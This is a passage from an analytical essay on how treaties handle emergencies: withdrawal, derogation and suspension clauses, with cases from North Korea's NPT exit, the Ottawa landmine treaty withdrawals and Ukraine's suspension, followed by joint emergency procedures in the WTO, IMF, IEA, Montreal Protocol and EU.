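The notice period had left time for a deal, as intended. But nothing in Article X provides for suspending a withdrawal, and North Korea later took advantage of this. On 10 January 2003, during a new crisis over its nuclear programme, it announced that it was ending the suspension and would leave the treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice.

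There are at least three views of what this did:

| View | Reasoning | When North Korea left |
|---|---|---|
| The old notice revived | North Korea had paused the three months in 1993, not cancelled them | 11 January 2003 |
| The 2003 announcement was a new notice | A state can cancel a notice but cannot save part of it for later, so the three months started again | 10 April 2003 |
| The withdrawal was defective | North Korea never gave a proper notice with proper reasons, or could not use the clause to escape the consequences of earlier breaches | Never |

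The second view is the most convincing of the three. The three months' notice is meant to give other states time to respond to a particular crisis, and one day's warning in 2003 was too short for that. Under the third view, the departing state would have to do more than Article X clearly requires, especially since the clause lets that state judge its own reasons.

The choice between these views matters less for North Korea's earlier conduct, because a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving a treaty. It matters a great deal for later conduct, such as North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. The test breached the NPT on the third view, but not on the first two, under which North Korea had already left the treaty.

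The parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member of the treaty. At a meeting in 2003, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate in his custody so that nobody would have to rule on whether it still had a seat. After the 2006 nuclear test, the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty, which did not make clear whether it had left. The Council also ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, a duty that would apply whether or not it was still a party.

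Notice periods for withdrawal vary a good deal between treaties. In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau compared withdrawal clauses across a random sample of treaties and found that the notice period varies with the kind of cooperation problem the parties face. In a nuclear treaty, a longer period gives other states more time to negotiate or prepare, but a government that believes its survival is at stake won't wait a year and may break the treaty instead.

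### Landmines on the Russian border

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel landmines, which maim and kill civilians long after a war is over. Article 20 allows a state to withdraw on six months' notice, with a full explanation of its reasons. Unusually, if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

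The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 parties before five left. Russia has never joined, and it has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. In March 2025 the governments of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving, and Finland followed in April. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that all five deposited their withdrawals between 27 June and 20 August, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December. Poland left last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

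None of the five was at war, so the safeguard did not prevent them from leaving, and it may even have led them to leave sooner. Suppose Norland expects an invasion within two years and thinks it will need mines. If it gives notice now, it will be free of the treaty in six months. If it waits until it is invaded, it will be bound until the war ends, when it no longer needs the mines. A clause that stops parties from leaving in wartime therefore gives a state that fears war a reason to leave in peacetime, even though the war may never come. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again.

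The departing states must still obey general humanitarian law, including its ban on indiscriminate weapons. It is more doubtful whether customary law also bans anti-personnel mines as such. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* argues that it may be hard to use customary law to hold Finland or Lithuania to their Ottawa commitments once they have left.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine was in a different position because it was already at war, so a notice of withdrawal would have had no effect until the war ended. Its Foreign Ministry complained in June 2025 that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an advantage, and that the treaty restricted Ukraine's right of self-defence. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry as saying that nobody could have foreseen these circumstances when Ukraine joined. In parliament,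 299 of the 334 members present voted for suspension and none voted against, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*.

Ukraine's notice suspending the landmine treaty, circulated by the United Nations (2025), is a single sentence that cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in general terms. The suspension took effect on 17 July 2025, the day before the UN recorded the notice. The notice gives no reasons and no end date, whereas Ukraine's 2022 notice of derogation from the Covenant set out its emergency measures in detail.

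Ukraine gave its reasons in the draft law, which Human Rights Watch (2025) summarises in a paper opposing the suspension. Ukraine argued that the landmine treaty says nothing about suspension, so the Vienna Convention's general rules apply. It relied on Article 62, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Ukraine said that when it joined the treaty, it had counted on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook not to use force against it, and that the invasion had removed this basis for its consent.

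Human Rights Watch replies that the treaty's bans apply "under any circumstances", which must include war. The treaty also allows no reservations, so a state cannot exempt itself from particular duties when it joins. Human Rights Watch adds that Ukraine could have foreseen some war, even if not this one, and accepted the bans knowing that. Finally, it argues that Ukraine cannot use Article 62 of the Vienna Convention in a war, because Article 73 leaves aside questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities between states.

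The argument from Article 73 is weaker than the others. If the Vienna Convention does not cover the effect of war on treaties, other rules must, and those might in principle allow a suspension, though probably not of a treaty written partly to regulate war. Article 20 of the landmine treaty is a stronger objection to Ukraine's suspension. It keeps a state at war from leaving until the war is over, so it would make little sense to let that state suspend all its duties immediately.

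Ukraine's complaint about fairness is stronger, because the treaty holds a state under attack to a rule its attacker never accepted. But the parties adopted the ban to protect civilians, not in exchange for a promise from Russia, and most of the civilians at risk from mines in this war are Ukrainian. Ukraine's right of self-defence does not settle the matter either, since the International Court of Justice held in its nuclear weapons opinion that self-defence must comply with humanitarian law.

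Other parties formally objected. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia, and Responsible Statecraft adds Australia, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom. It argues that under the Vienna Convention procedure Ukraine had invoked, these objections should stop the suspension from taking effect. In December 2025 the treaty's parties met in Geneva without Ukraine, and their final report affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Mine Action Review, which monitors mine clearance, calls Ukraine's statement "without legal effect".

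In terms of the three senses of "bind", the ban is almost certainly still valid for Ukraine, the other parties have reviewed and rejected its claim to have suspended the treaty, and its compliance is doubtful. The United States had already announced in late 2024 that it would supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, which the treaty forbids a party to acquire. A year after the Geneva meeting, Ukraine still maintains that the treaty is suspended for the duration of the war.

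The meeting responded more mildly to the five states that were leaving, expressing "regret" and calling the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too weak. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the withdrawals harmful but lawful. It is awkward that five states at peace could lawfully leave the treaty for good, while a state fighting an invasion could not lawfully suspend it just for the duration of the war.

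### Which keeps more of the law in force?

Derogation usually keeps more of a treaty in force than withdrawal does, though not at first. Under Norland's treaty on DNA synthesisers, a ninety-day derogation suspends only the export cap, which applies again on day 91. Withdrawal requires six months' notice, during which both the cap and the duty to register machines still apply, so it is useless as an emergency measure. Both obligations end when the notice runs out.

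Derogation has less of an advantage over withdrawal if the state keeps renewing it. A twenty-year derogation from the cap is not very different from no longer being bound by it, although Norland would still have to register its machines and answer to whoever supervises the treaty. If Norland withdrew, other states could no longer use the treaty to hold it accountable for what it did afterwards.

Strict review of a derogation can also lead a state to withdraw from the treaty. After a military coup in 1967, Greece derogated from the European Convention. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the court, found that there had been no emergency threatening the life of the nation. The military government left the Convention, and Greece rejoined only after that government fell in 1974. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, which guards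 against this. When North Korea tried to leave the Covenant in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it could do so only if all the other parties agreed, and the Human Rights Committee said that the Covenant does not permit withdrawal at all.

Derogation suits human rights treaties partly because a state can usually resume compliance. A government can lift a curfew and release detainees, though it can't undo the time they spent in detention. But a mine laid during a ninety-day derogation may still kill a farmer thirty years later, and a state that built a nuclear bomb during a derogation from the NPT would still have it when the derogation ended. This is a good reason for weapons treaties not to let parties suspend their central bans.

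It is a weaker reason for giving states no option but withdrawal. A treaty could allow derogation only from duties that a state can later resume without lasting harm. Anyone drafting a withdrawal clause for an AI treaty faces the same choice. The Ottawa treaty, for example, could have let a state at war postpone the deadline for destroying its stockpile while keeping the ban on laying mines. That would not have given Ukraine the weapon it wanted, but it might have reassured Finland or Poland enough to stay.

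## What goes wrong when each state judges its own emergency?

If the landmine treaty had not allowed withdrawal, Finland and Poland might never have joined it, or they might now be preparing to break it openly. Exception clauses can likewise bring states into a treaty and keep them from breaking it. But a state that decides for itself whether it faces an emergency can lie or make an honest mistake, and when many states are each free to act alone, such mistakes can do great harm.

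### A price for using the clause

Some of the evidence that exception clauses help comes from trade. WTO rules let a country charge anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that countries with the domestic machinery to use these duties were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. (Joining the WTO also leads countries to set up this machinery, and the study corrected for that.)

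Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, used game theory to work out when an escape clause is worth having. In their model, two countries have a trade agreement, and unpredictable events change how hard domestic firms press each government for protection from imports. A government under pressure can keep to the agreement, break it, or use the escape clause. If it breaks the agreement, the other country retaliates and cooperation ends for good. If it uses the clause, it can raise its trade barriers for one period, provided it visibly accepts a penalty, and then return to the agreement. The other country tolerates this because it may need the clause itself later.

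Suppose the treaty's future benefits are worth 50 to Norland. Falsely claiming an emergency, for example to protect a shoe factory before an election, would gain it 15. Acting against a real emergency would gain it 60.

| Price of using the clause | Pretext worth 15 | Real emergency worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Norland pays and gains 5 | Norland pays, gains 50 and returns to the treaty |
| 20 | Norland obeys the treaty | Norland pays, gains 40 and returns to the treaty |
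| 70 | Norland obeys the treaty | Norland breaks the treaty for good, since 60 is more than the 50 it gives up |

A price of 20 deters Norland from using the clause on a pretext but not in a real emergency. At 10, Norland uses the clause whenever it is convenient. At 70, Norland won't use it even in a real emergency, so the first one destroys the treaty. No court has to collect the price, because a government that wants others to trust it again has a reason to pay. The treaty's institutions only need to check that it has paid and tell the other members.

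The GATT's record gives some support to the idea that states use an exception less when they lose something by using it. Article XIX lets a country restrict a damaging surge of imports, but the country used to have to compensate the exporters or accept equivalent retaliation. Anti-dumping duties had no such requirement. Rosendorff and Milner cite 150 uses of Article XIX between 1950 and 1994, against more than 2,000 uses of the anti-dumping clause since 1970. In the 1990s, governments eased the terms of Article XIX by removing the right to retaliate for the first three years.

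Later research by Krzysztof Pelc, however, which Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, found that compensation and retaliation had come to play only a trivial role in Article XIX long before then. Instead, a government had to show that it met the clause's conditions, and other members could challenge its claim in a formal dispute. A clause can therefore discourage pretexts by requiring a state either to compensate other members or to prove that it meets the conditions. The GATT's security exception requires no compensation, and a state that fails to prove its case can still block the ruling by appealing.

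Payment is also a poor test in a catastrophe because it shows how much a government wants a measure, not whether the emergency is real. A pretext worth 60 to a powerful industry passes the test as easily as a real epidemic, and a poor country with a real epidemic may be unable to pay. Governments will also pay less when they care less about future cooperation, and one that expects to be destroyed next month may not pay anything.

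### The most mistaken state decides

A price does little to prevent honest errors. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. Even if all twenty want what is best for the world, the country with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them.

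Under the unilateralist's curse, if any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the most mistaken one tends to decide. The problem gets worse as the number of actors grows. The highest bidder in an auction tends to overpay for much the same reason. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

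A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose five states each assess whether a new virus calls for emergency measures. Each is right 90% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, and their errors are independent. If there is no real danger, the chance that all five recognise this is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is therefore 41%. The results change a great deal if several states have to agree:

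| States that must agree | Real emergencies detected | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.999% | 41% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

Majority rule works well because it fails only if at least three of the five states make the same mistake. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem from unilateral action, since one mistaken state can block the other four. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example.

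False alarms matter more when real emergencies are rare. Suppose the five states assess 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are real. If any one state can act alone, states will respond to practically all 50 real emergencies, but also to about 389 false alarms. If a majority must agree, they will respond to 49 or 50 of the real emergencies and about eight false alarms. If all five must agree, they will respond to almost no false alarms but miss about 20 real emergencies.

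Whether to require three votes or four depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studied this question for a scheme to cool the planet. The scheme might cost only about eight billion dollars a year, which a single state with a medium-sized economy could afford if it believed it was in peril. In the simplest version of his model, each state that gets cooling it does not want suffers a loss of λ, and each state that wants cooling and does not get it suffers a loss of 1 − λ. Cooling then reduces total losses only if the share of states in favour is greater than λ. If unwanted cooling is three times as harmful as being refused wanted cooling, λ is 0.75, and the scheme should need more than three-quarters of the votes.

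In Weitzman's model, states disagree because their interests differ, as when one needs cooler summers and another fears for its rainfall. In the unilateralist's curse, states share the same aim and disagree only about the facts. Real emergencies usually involve both kinds of disagreement, so a vote that corrects factual errors well may still impose the majority's interests on the other states.

### Why a vote does worse in practice

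The majority's low error rate depends on independent assessments, but governments share intelligence, satellite data and scientific advisers. Suppose that in 5% of cases one faulty source misleads all five states, while each state is still right 90% of the time overall. The majority's rate of false alarms rises from 0.9% to about 5.1%, and requiring unanimity would still leave it at 5% or more. If all five always rely on the same source, their vote is no more accurate than one state's judgment.

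States may also have reason to vote against their own evidence. Suppose Norland's evidence suggests there is no emergency. Under a unanimity rule, its vote changes the outcome only if the other four states vote yes. Norland can reason that, in that case, the other four have probably seen signs of danger and its own evidence is probably wrong. If each state's evidence is 90% accurate, four warnings and one reassurance favour a real emergency by 729 to 1, which outweighs the rarity of real emergencies in the example above. So Norland votes yes. If every state reasons like this, a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence of an emergency than it seems.

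*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested this reasoning on groups of three and six people making a jury-like decision. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fit the theory better than group verdicts did.

Unanimity is suspect for a different reason if one powerful state can pressure the others. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that where someone may have captured the judges, a conviction with some dissent is more trustworthy than a unanimous one. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as having followed this rule.

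Voting also takes time. If an outbreak doubles every three days, a twelve-day debate leaves sixteen times as many cases. For a dangerous enough disease, it may be better to act on one state's judgement that is 90% reliable than to wait for a group judgement that is 99% reliable. Bostrom and colleagues point out that consultation can even cause the harm it is meant to prevent, because the disputed act is sometimes the release of information, such as how to make a virus more contagious, and consulting everyone who has a say may mean sharing the details with them.

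They also consider actors who cannot consult one another. Each can ask what the evidence would imply if it turned out to be the most optimistic of the group, and demand a larger expected benefit before acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse afflicts naive actors, not those that allow for their own fallibility. The mathematics is correct, but a government that thinks its people are about to die seems unlikely to discount its own estimate because of how many other governments could act.

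### Imitation, retaliation and costs for others

Governments also react to one another. If Norland declares an emergency, Sudmark may treat that as evidence and declare one too. A third government may then count two warnings when there was only one. When many governments closed their borders in early 2020, it was hard to tell imitation from separate reactions to the same virus.

Retaliation is easier to observe in trade. *Cooperation in Hard Times* (Davis and Pelc 2017) cites earlier research showing that industries and states hit by anti-dumping duties become more likely to use such duties themselves. In a catastrophe, the same pattern could cut off essential goods. Norland might ban exports of a vaccine ingredient to protect its own supply, and Sudmark might respond by banning exports of glass vials. Neither country could then make the vaccine, even if each government sincerely considered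 its ban necessary.

Countries can also shift the costs of a crisis onto others without intending to. When demand collapses at home, firms sell their surplus, which Davis and Pelc call "distress goods", in healthier economies. Governments there respond with more trade barriers.

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a country escapes its duties for one period and then resumes them. In practice, a government has to decide when an emergency is over, and those who benefit from the measures have a reason to say that it is not. The unilateralist's curse also applies to ending the measures. If five countries have each closed their stretch of a road, lorries can use the whole road again only when the most fearful government reopens its stretch. Helfer reports that governments that derogate from human rights law tend to do so for several years in a row where courts are weak or voters cannot easily remove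 their leaders.

### How often do states use or abuse these clauses?

Abuse is hard to count because governments often have mixed motives. A ban on an imported food may protect consumers and also please local farmers. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) defends such measures, arguing that exceptions channel protectionist pressure into promoting public goods. It proposes that an exception should cover a measure if the measure's main aim is one the exception permits. Under that test, some measures that critics call pretexts would be lawful.

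Most studies therefore measure how often states use a clause, and in what circumstances. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, concentrated in 191 of 5,416 treaties (3.5%). Trade measures are much more common, but some respond to real shocks. An analysis on the economics site VoxEU found that anti-dumping duties and similar tariffs partly follow changes in imports, as theories of cooperation predict. Security claims were once rare, but the Cato Institute counted more than a dozen pending WTO disputes over them in 2022, most of them about the American steel and aluminium tariffs.

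Davis and Pelc provide the best evidence that governments can restrain themselves without a court forcing them to. Using data on trade protection from 1996 to 2011, they found that countries used trade remedies, such as anti-dumping duties, more when they were in a crisis of their own. But when conditions abroad also worsened substantially, the predicted probability that a country in severe crisis would open a new investigation into imports fell by 40%. Governments could legally have restricted trade much more. By one estimate, world trade would have fallen by 7.7% if every country had raised its tariffs to the permitted maximum.

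Davis and Pelc attribute this restraint mainly to fear of retaliation, which international monitoring strengthens by making new barriers easy to see. The restraint may not carry over to a deadlier emergency. A government that keeps its tariffs low can still raise them next month if others cheat, but it cannot get back vaccine doses it has given away.

Helfer concludes that derogation clauses, which let states suspend some of their obligations under human rights treaties in an emergency, "appear to matter least where they are needed most". He describes a 2011 study by Eric Neumayer, which found that autocratic governments violated more rights during declared emergencies, including some that the treaties never allow a state to suspend. Neumayer found no such increase when democracies derogated.

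Strict review can make exceptions too hard to use. *WTO General Exceptions*, Rangel's report for the campaign group Public Citizen, found that only two of 48 attempts to use the WTO's general exceptions, such as the one for protecting health, had succeeded. The 48 cases may have been unusually weak, but such a low success rate could discourage governments with a genuine need from invoking the exceptions.

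Governments that find a treaty's exception hard to use may look for another way around the treaty. While Article XIX was burdensome to use, importing countries pressed exporters to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales. Pelc's *Making and Bending International Rules* (2016) discusses a "Law of Constant Protection", which holds that any barrier a treaty removes reappears in another form. Jagdish Bhagwati, the economist who coined the phrase, thought the law implausible over the long run because trade as a whole became much freer after 1950. Pelc thinks exception clauses can be used to identify real need and keep emergency measures out of normal times, but can do little to regulate what a state does during the emergency.

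### When a state knows its own danger best

The calculation with five assessors assumes that they are equally well informed, but often they are not. If an unknown disease breaks out in Norland, Norland's doctors have seen the patients, while foreign ministries have only read reports. Suppose Norland is right 99% of the time and each of the other four states 60%. A majority of the five would be right only 82% of the time, so the group would do better to leave the decision to Norland.

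Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that lone dissenters have sometimes been right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought the leak would do more harm than good. They reply that people may remember such dissenters' successes better than their failures.

Local knowledge is a good reason to let a state judge its own emergency if the danger and the effects of its measures are both mostly at home. Norland should not need a vote by other states to close its own schools. Local knowledge is a much weaker reason when the evidence is in another country. Sudmark knew more than Norland about the laboratory Norland wanted to bomb, but Sudmark also had more reason to lie. Even a state that knows best may exaggerate, and other states cannot easily tell whether it has. They could ask for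 its evidence, or give its assessment extra weight, without leaving the whole decision to it.

A state that gives up the right to judge its own emergency also risks being outvoted on it. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common in those that decide by majority or weighted voting than in those that require unanimity. They argue that weaker states see the right to leave as insurance against decisions they cannot block. Majority rule may be the most accurate way to identify an emergency, but weaker states may accept it only if they can leave.

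## Where have joint procedures replaced unilateral exceptions?

In trade, finance, energy, ozone protection and the European Union, governments have handed part of the decision about an emergency to other states or to an international body. In each case they have kept some right to act alone, and how well the joint procedure works depends partly on how broad that right is.

### Import surges

Before 1995, governments seldom used Article XIX of the GATT against import surges. Many preferred "voluntary" deals with exporting countries, which covered products such as cars, steel and semiconductors, according to the WTO. These deals required neither proof of damage nor an end date.

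The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which took effect in 1995, aims to "re-establish multilateral control" over emergency limits on imports. A government that wants to impose one has to follow these steps:

1. Its authorities hold a public investigation, hear importers and exporters, and publish a report. They must find that rising imports are causing or threatening serious injury to domestic producers.
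2. If waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair, the government can impose a provisional tariff on preliminary evidence, for at most 200 days.
3. The full measure can last four years, or eight if a new investigation supports an extension. If it lasts more than a year, the government must relax it in stages.
4. The government negotiates compensation with the exporting countries. If the talks fail, they can retaliate, but they must wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the measure follows the rules.

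The agreement also banned the voluntary deals, and governments had to end the last of them by the close of 1999.

The importing government still decides whether there is an emergency. Other WTO members sit on a Committee on Safeguards, which can ask questions about a measure but cannot veto it. The Committee has a larger role when a government wants to cut one exporter's quota by more than the usual formula allows. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, which includes the safeguards rules, requires that government to first consult through the Committee and clearly demonstrate that the larger cut is justified.

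Judicial review comes after a safeguard is imposed. In March 2002 the United States imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30% on steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, and President Bush lifted them the next month, as the European Union was about to retaliate. When the United States imposed steel tariffs again in 2018, it cited national security instead. WTO law requires no investigation, time limit or compensation for a security measure, so the stricter rules on safeguards may have made the security exception more attractive.

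### A patent waiver after 623 days

In "exceptional circumstances", WTO members can jointly waive a duty for one or more members, but no state can grant itself a waiver. If members don't reach consensus within 90 days, three-quarters of all members can approve the waiver by vote. The waiver must have an end date, and members review it annually if it lasts more than a year.

In practice, WTO members almost never vote. On 2 October 2020, India and South Africa asked for a waiver of patents and other intellectual property rights on Covid-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. Britain gave its first vaccination outside a trial 67 days later. WTO members did not agree on a waiver until 17 June 2022, 623 days after the request. By then, the world had administered about twelve billion doses. The waiver covered only vaccine patents, for five years, and only developing countries could use it. Members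 gave themselves six months to decide whether to extend it to tests and treatments, but never agreed.

The consensus rule explains only part of the delay. More than 100 governments supported some form of waiver, but a vote would have needed 123 of the 164 members. Opponents, including the European Union and Switzerland, argued that factories and know-how were scarcer than patent licences, and that weaker patents would discourage research before the next pandemic. They may have been right about what was scarce, but either way, a procedure that takes 20 months to produce a narrow compromise is of little use in an epidemic.

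A government could also act alone by issuing a compulsory licence, which lets a local firm make a patented product without the owner's consent. In a national emergency, the government need not negotiate with the owner first. Israel, Hungary and Russia each licensed a Covid-19 medicine this way in 2020. But a licence had to serve mainly the home market. A country with no vaccine factory needs another country's factory to be free to export, and it cannot release that country from its patent duties. The 2022 waiver lifted the limit on exports.

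### Approval by the International Monetary Fund

In the 1930s, many governments short of foreign currency stopped their citizens and firms from paying foreigners. Members of the International Monetary Fund have given up part of their freedom to do this. Under the Fund's founding treaty, a member needs its approval to restrict current payments, such as payments for imports or interest on loans. The Executive Board decides by a majority of weighted votes. It generally expects a restriction to be temporary, to treat other members alike and to address a real shortage of foreign currency. Members can still control capital movements, such as purchases of foreign shares, without the Fund's approval.

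Ordinary approval has no deadline, and a government in a currency crisis often imposes controls first and seeks approval afterwards, for example while it negotiates a loan. It has reason to seek approval because the IMF can refuse to lend to a member that breaks its rules. Also, if a control is consistent with those rules, courts in other member countries must refuse to enforce certain currency contracts that violate the control. Approval therefore gives the government help from foreign courts that it could not get by acting alone.

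The Fund has a separate procedure for security restrictions, such as freezing an enemy's payments. In a 1952 decision, its Board accepted that the Fund was not a suitable place to debate military and political motives. A member should notify the Fund in advance if it can, and ordinarily no later than 30 days after imposing the restriction. If the member receives no objection within 30 days of the notice, it may assume that the Fund has none. The state still decides first, as under Article XXI of the GATT, but other members get written notice and a fixed time to respond. This check is weak, since the Fund seems to object rarely, if ever.

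The Board can also suspend some of the Fund's own rules in an emergency, for up to a year. A suspension requires 85% of the total votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block it.

### Oil shortages

During the 1973 oil embargo, importing countries bid against one another for cargoes, and some restricted exports to their neighbours. In 1974 a group of them founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Members that are net importers must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports.

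Under the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, if IEA members together lose oil equal to 7% of their normal consumption, every member must cut consumption by 7% and share the available oil by a formula. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. A single member that loses more than 7% can also claim oil from the others.

The procedure is designed to prevent delay. The IEA's Secretariat, its permanent staff, first reports that a threshold has been or will be crossed. A committee of government officials has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The Governing Board then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to decide. Unless the Board votes to stop or change the measures within those eight days, members must carry them out within the next 15 days.

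The treaty's emergency measures go ahead unless enough members vote to stop them, whereas a WTO waiver requires members' agreement. Stopping the measures is difficult. Under the 2022 voting table, which lists thirty members, at least 23 would have to vote against a general programme, and 27 against oil-sharing for a single country. Any eight members could therefore preserve the general programme, and any four could preserve oil-sharing for one country. The United States had 24% of the combined votes, which was not enough to block either measure.

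A fixed threshold can also miss a crisis. After the Iranian revolution in 1979, oil prices more than doubled, although the group's supply loss stayed below the 7% threshold. Members have since relied on a looser procedure. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes how the Secretariat estimates the loss, consults industry and recommends a response, and members then agree to release stocks. They have done so six times: in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in 2026.

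The 2026 release was the largest. War in the Middle East began on 28 February and soon cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. Argus reported that Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, at first called this a temporary logistical disruption and said there were no plans for collective action. He then called an extraordinary meeting for 10 March. On 11 March, eleven days after the war began, all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available (IEA, 2026). That was more than double the 183 million barrels released in 2022 (Bloomberg, *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves*, 2026).

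Delivery was much slower. Members pledged 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan (IEA, 2026). Seven months later they had released about 330 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). In October the G7 governments announced a release of 100 million barrels, but Euronews' *G7’s 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (2026) found that this was the unfinished part of the March pledge. In November the IEA expected another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027, according to Lenta.ru's *Мировые запасы нефти решили откупорить* (2026). Members probably agreed so quickly in part because the decision let each choose a timetable that suited its circumstances.

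The release was also small compared with the loss. About 20 million barrels a day passed through the strait in 2025, so 400 million barrels would replace twenty days of that traffic. Amin Nasser, the head of the oil company Saudi Aramco, thought such releases would give the world economy only brief relief.

Meanwhile, other governments acted alone. In April 2026 Birol complained that several countries, which he did not name, were holding on to stocks and restricting exports, according to Reuters' *IMF, World Bank, IEA urge countries to stop hoarding energy supplies* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *IMF warns against fuel hoarding* mentions Chinese bans on fuel exports, and OPIS's *FACTBOX* reports that Russia banned diesel exports for the rest of July. Neither country is an IEA member. The GATT permits temporary export bans to relieve critical shortages of essential goods, so some of these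 measures may have been lawful. IEA members can also use their own stocks in a domestic crisis if they inform the Secretariat, and can leave the agreement on twelve months' notice.

### Ozone and shipping rules

Governments that share emergency powers also need a way to update the rules as the facts change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on any chemical already covered through a decision called an adjustment. A party must circulate its proposal six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those voting, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification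 by national parliaments. It normally takes effect six months after the UN circulates it.

The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. In September 2007 the parties adjusted the timetable for HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many uses, and the change bound all parties within eight months. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties added HFCs by amendment in October 2016, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

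The parties to the Montreal Protocol have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody has tested how an outvoted state would react. The possibility of a vote may still help, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain rather than refuse. Accepting adjustments in advance also raises a constitutional objection, because the state agrees to duties its parliament has never seen. In 2006 an American appeals court held that some of the parties' later decisions on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not law that American courts could enforce.

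The parties kept a small unilateral exception for that pesticide. In 1997 they decided that a state could use up to 20 tonnes of it in an emergency after notifying the Protocol's secretariat. Experts then assess the use and report to the next meeting. This lets a state act immediately on its own judgement while limiting the harm that a mistaken or dishonest claim can do.

Shipping treaties use another method, tacit acceptance. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of its parties to expressly accept an amendment before it took effect, and six sets of amendments never came into force. Under its 1974 successor, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, after the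 attacks of 11 September 2001, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

Unlike an ozone adjustment, a shipping amendment does not bind a state that objects in time. This right to object makes the procedure easier for governments to accept, but it is less useful than it looks because a shipowner whose government objects may still have to follow the new rule to enter foreign ports.

### Emergency powers in the European Union

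The early treaties of what became the European Union relied on clauses that let a member state in trouble depart from the common rules for a while. Cinnirella (2025), in *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union*, describes a gradual shift to clauses that let the Union's institutions respond instead. Nobody can declare a general EU emergency. Each kind of crisis has its own article:

| Emergency | Who activates the power | What follows |
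|---|---|---|
| Severe economic difficulties, especially shortages | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Economic measures, such as cuts in gas use |
| A state in financial trouble beyond its control | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Temporary financial help |
| Payment difficulties in a state outside the euro | The Council, on the Commission's recommendation | Financial help, if earlier steps fail |
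| A sudden inflow of people from outside the Union | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Provisional measures to help the states affected |
| A terrorist attack or disaster | The state affected, if it cannot cope | The Union and the other members must help |
| Armed aggression | The state attacked | The other members must give aid |

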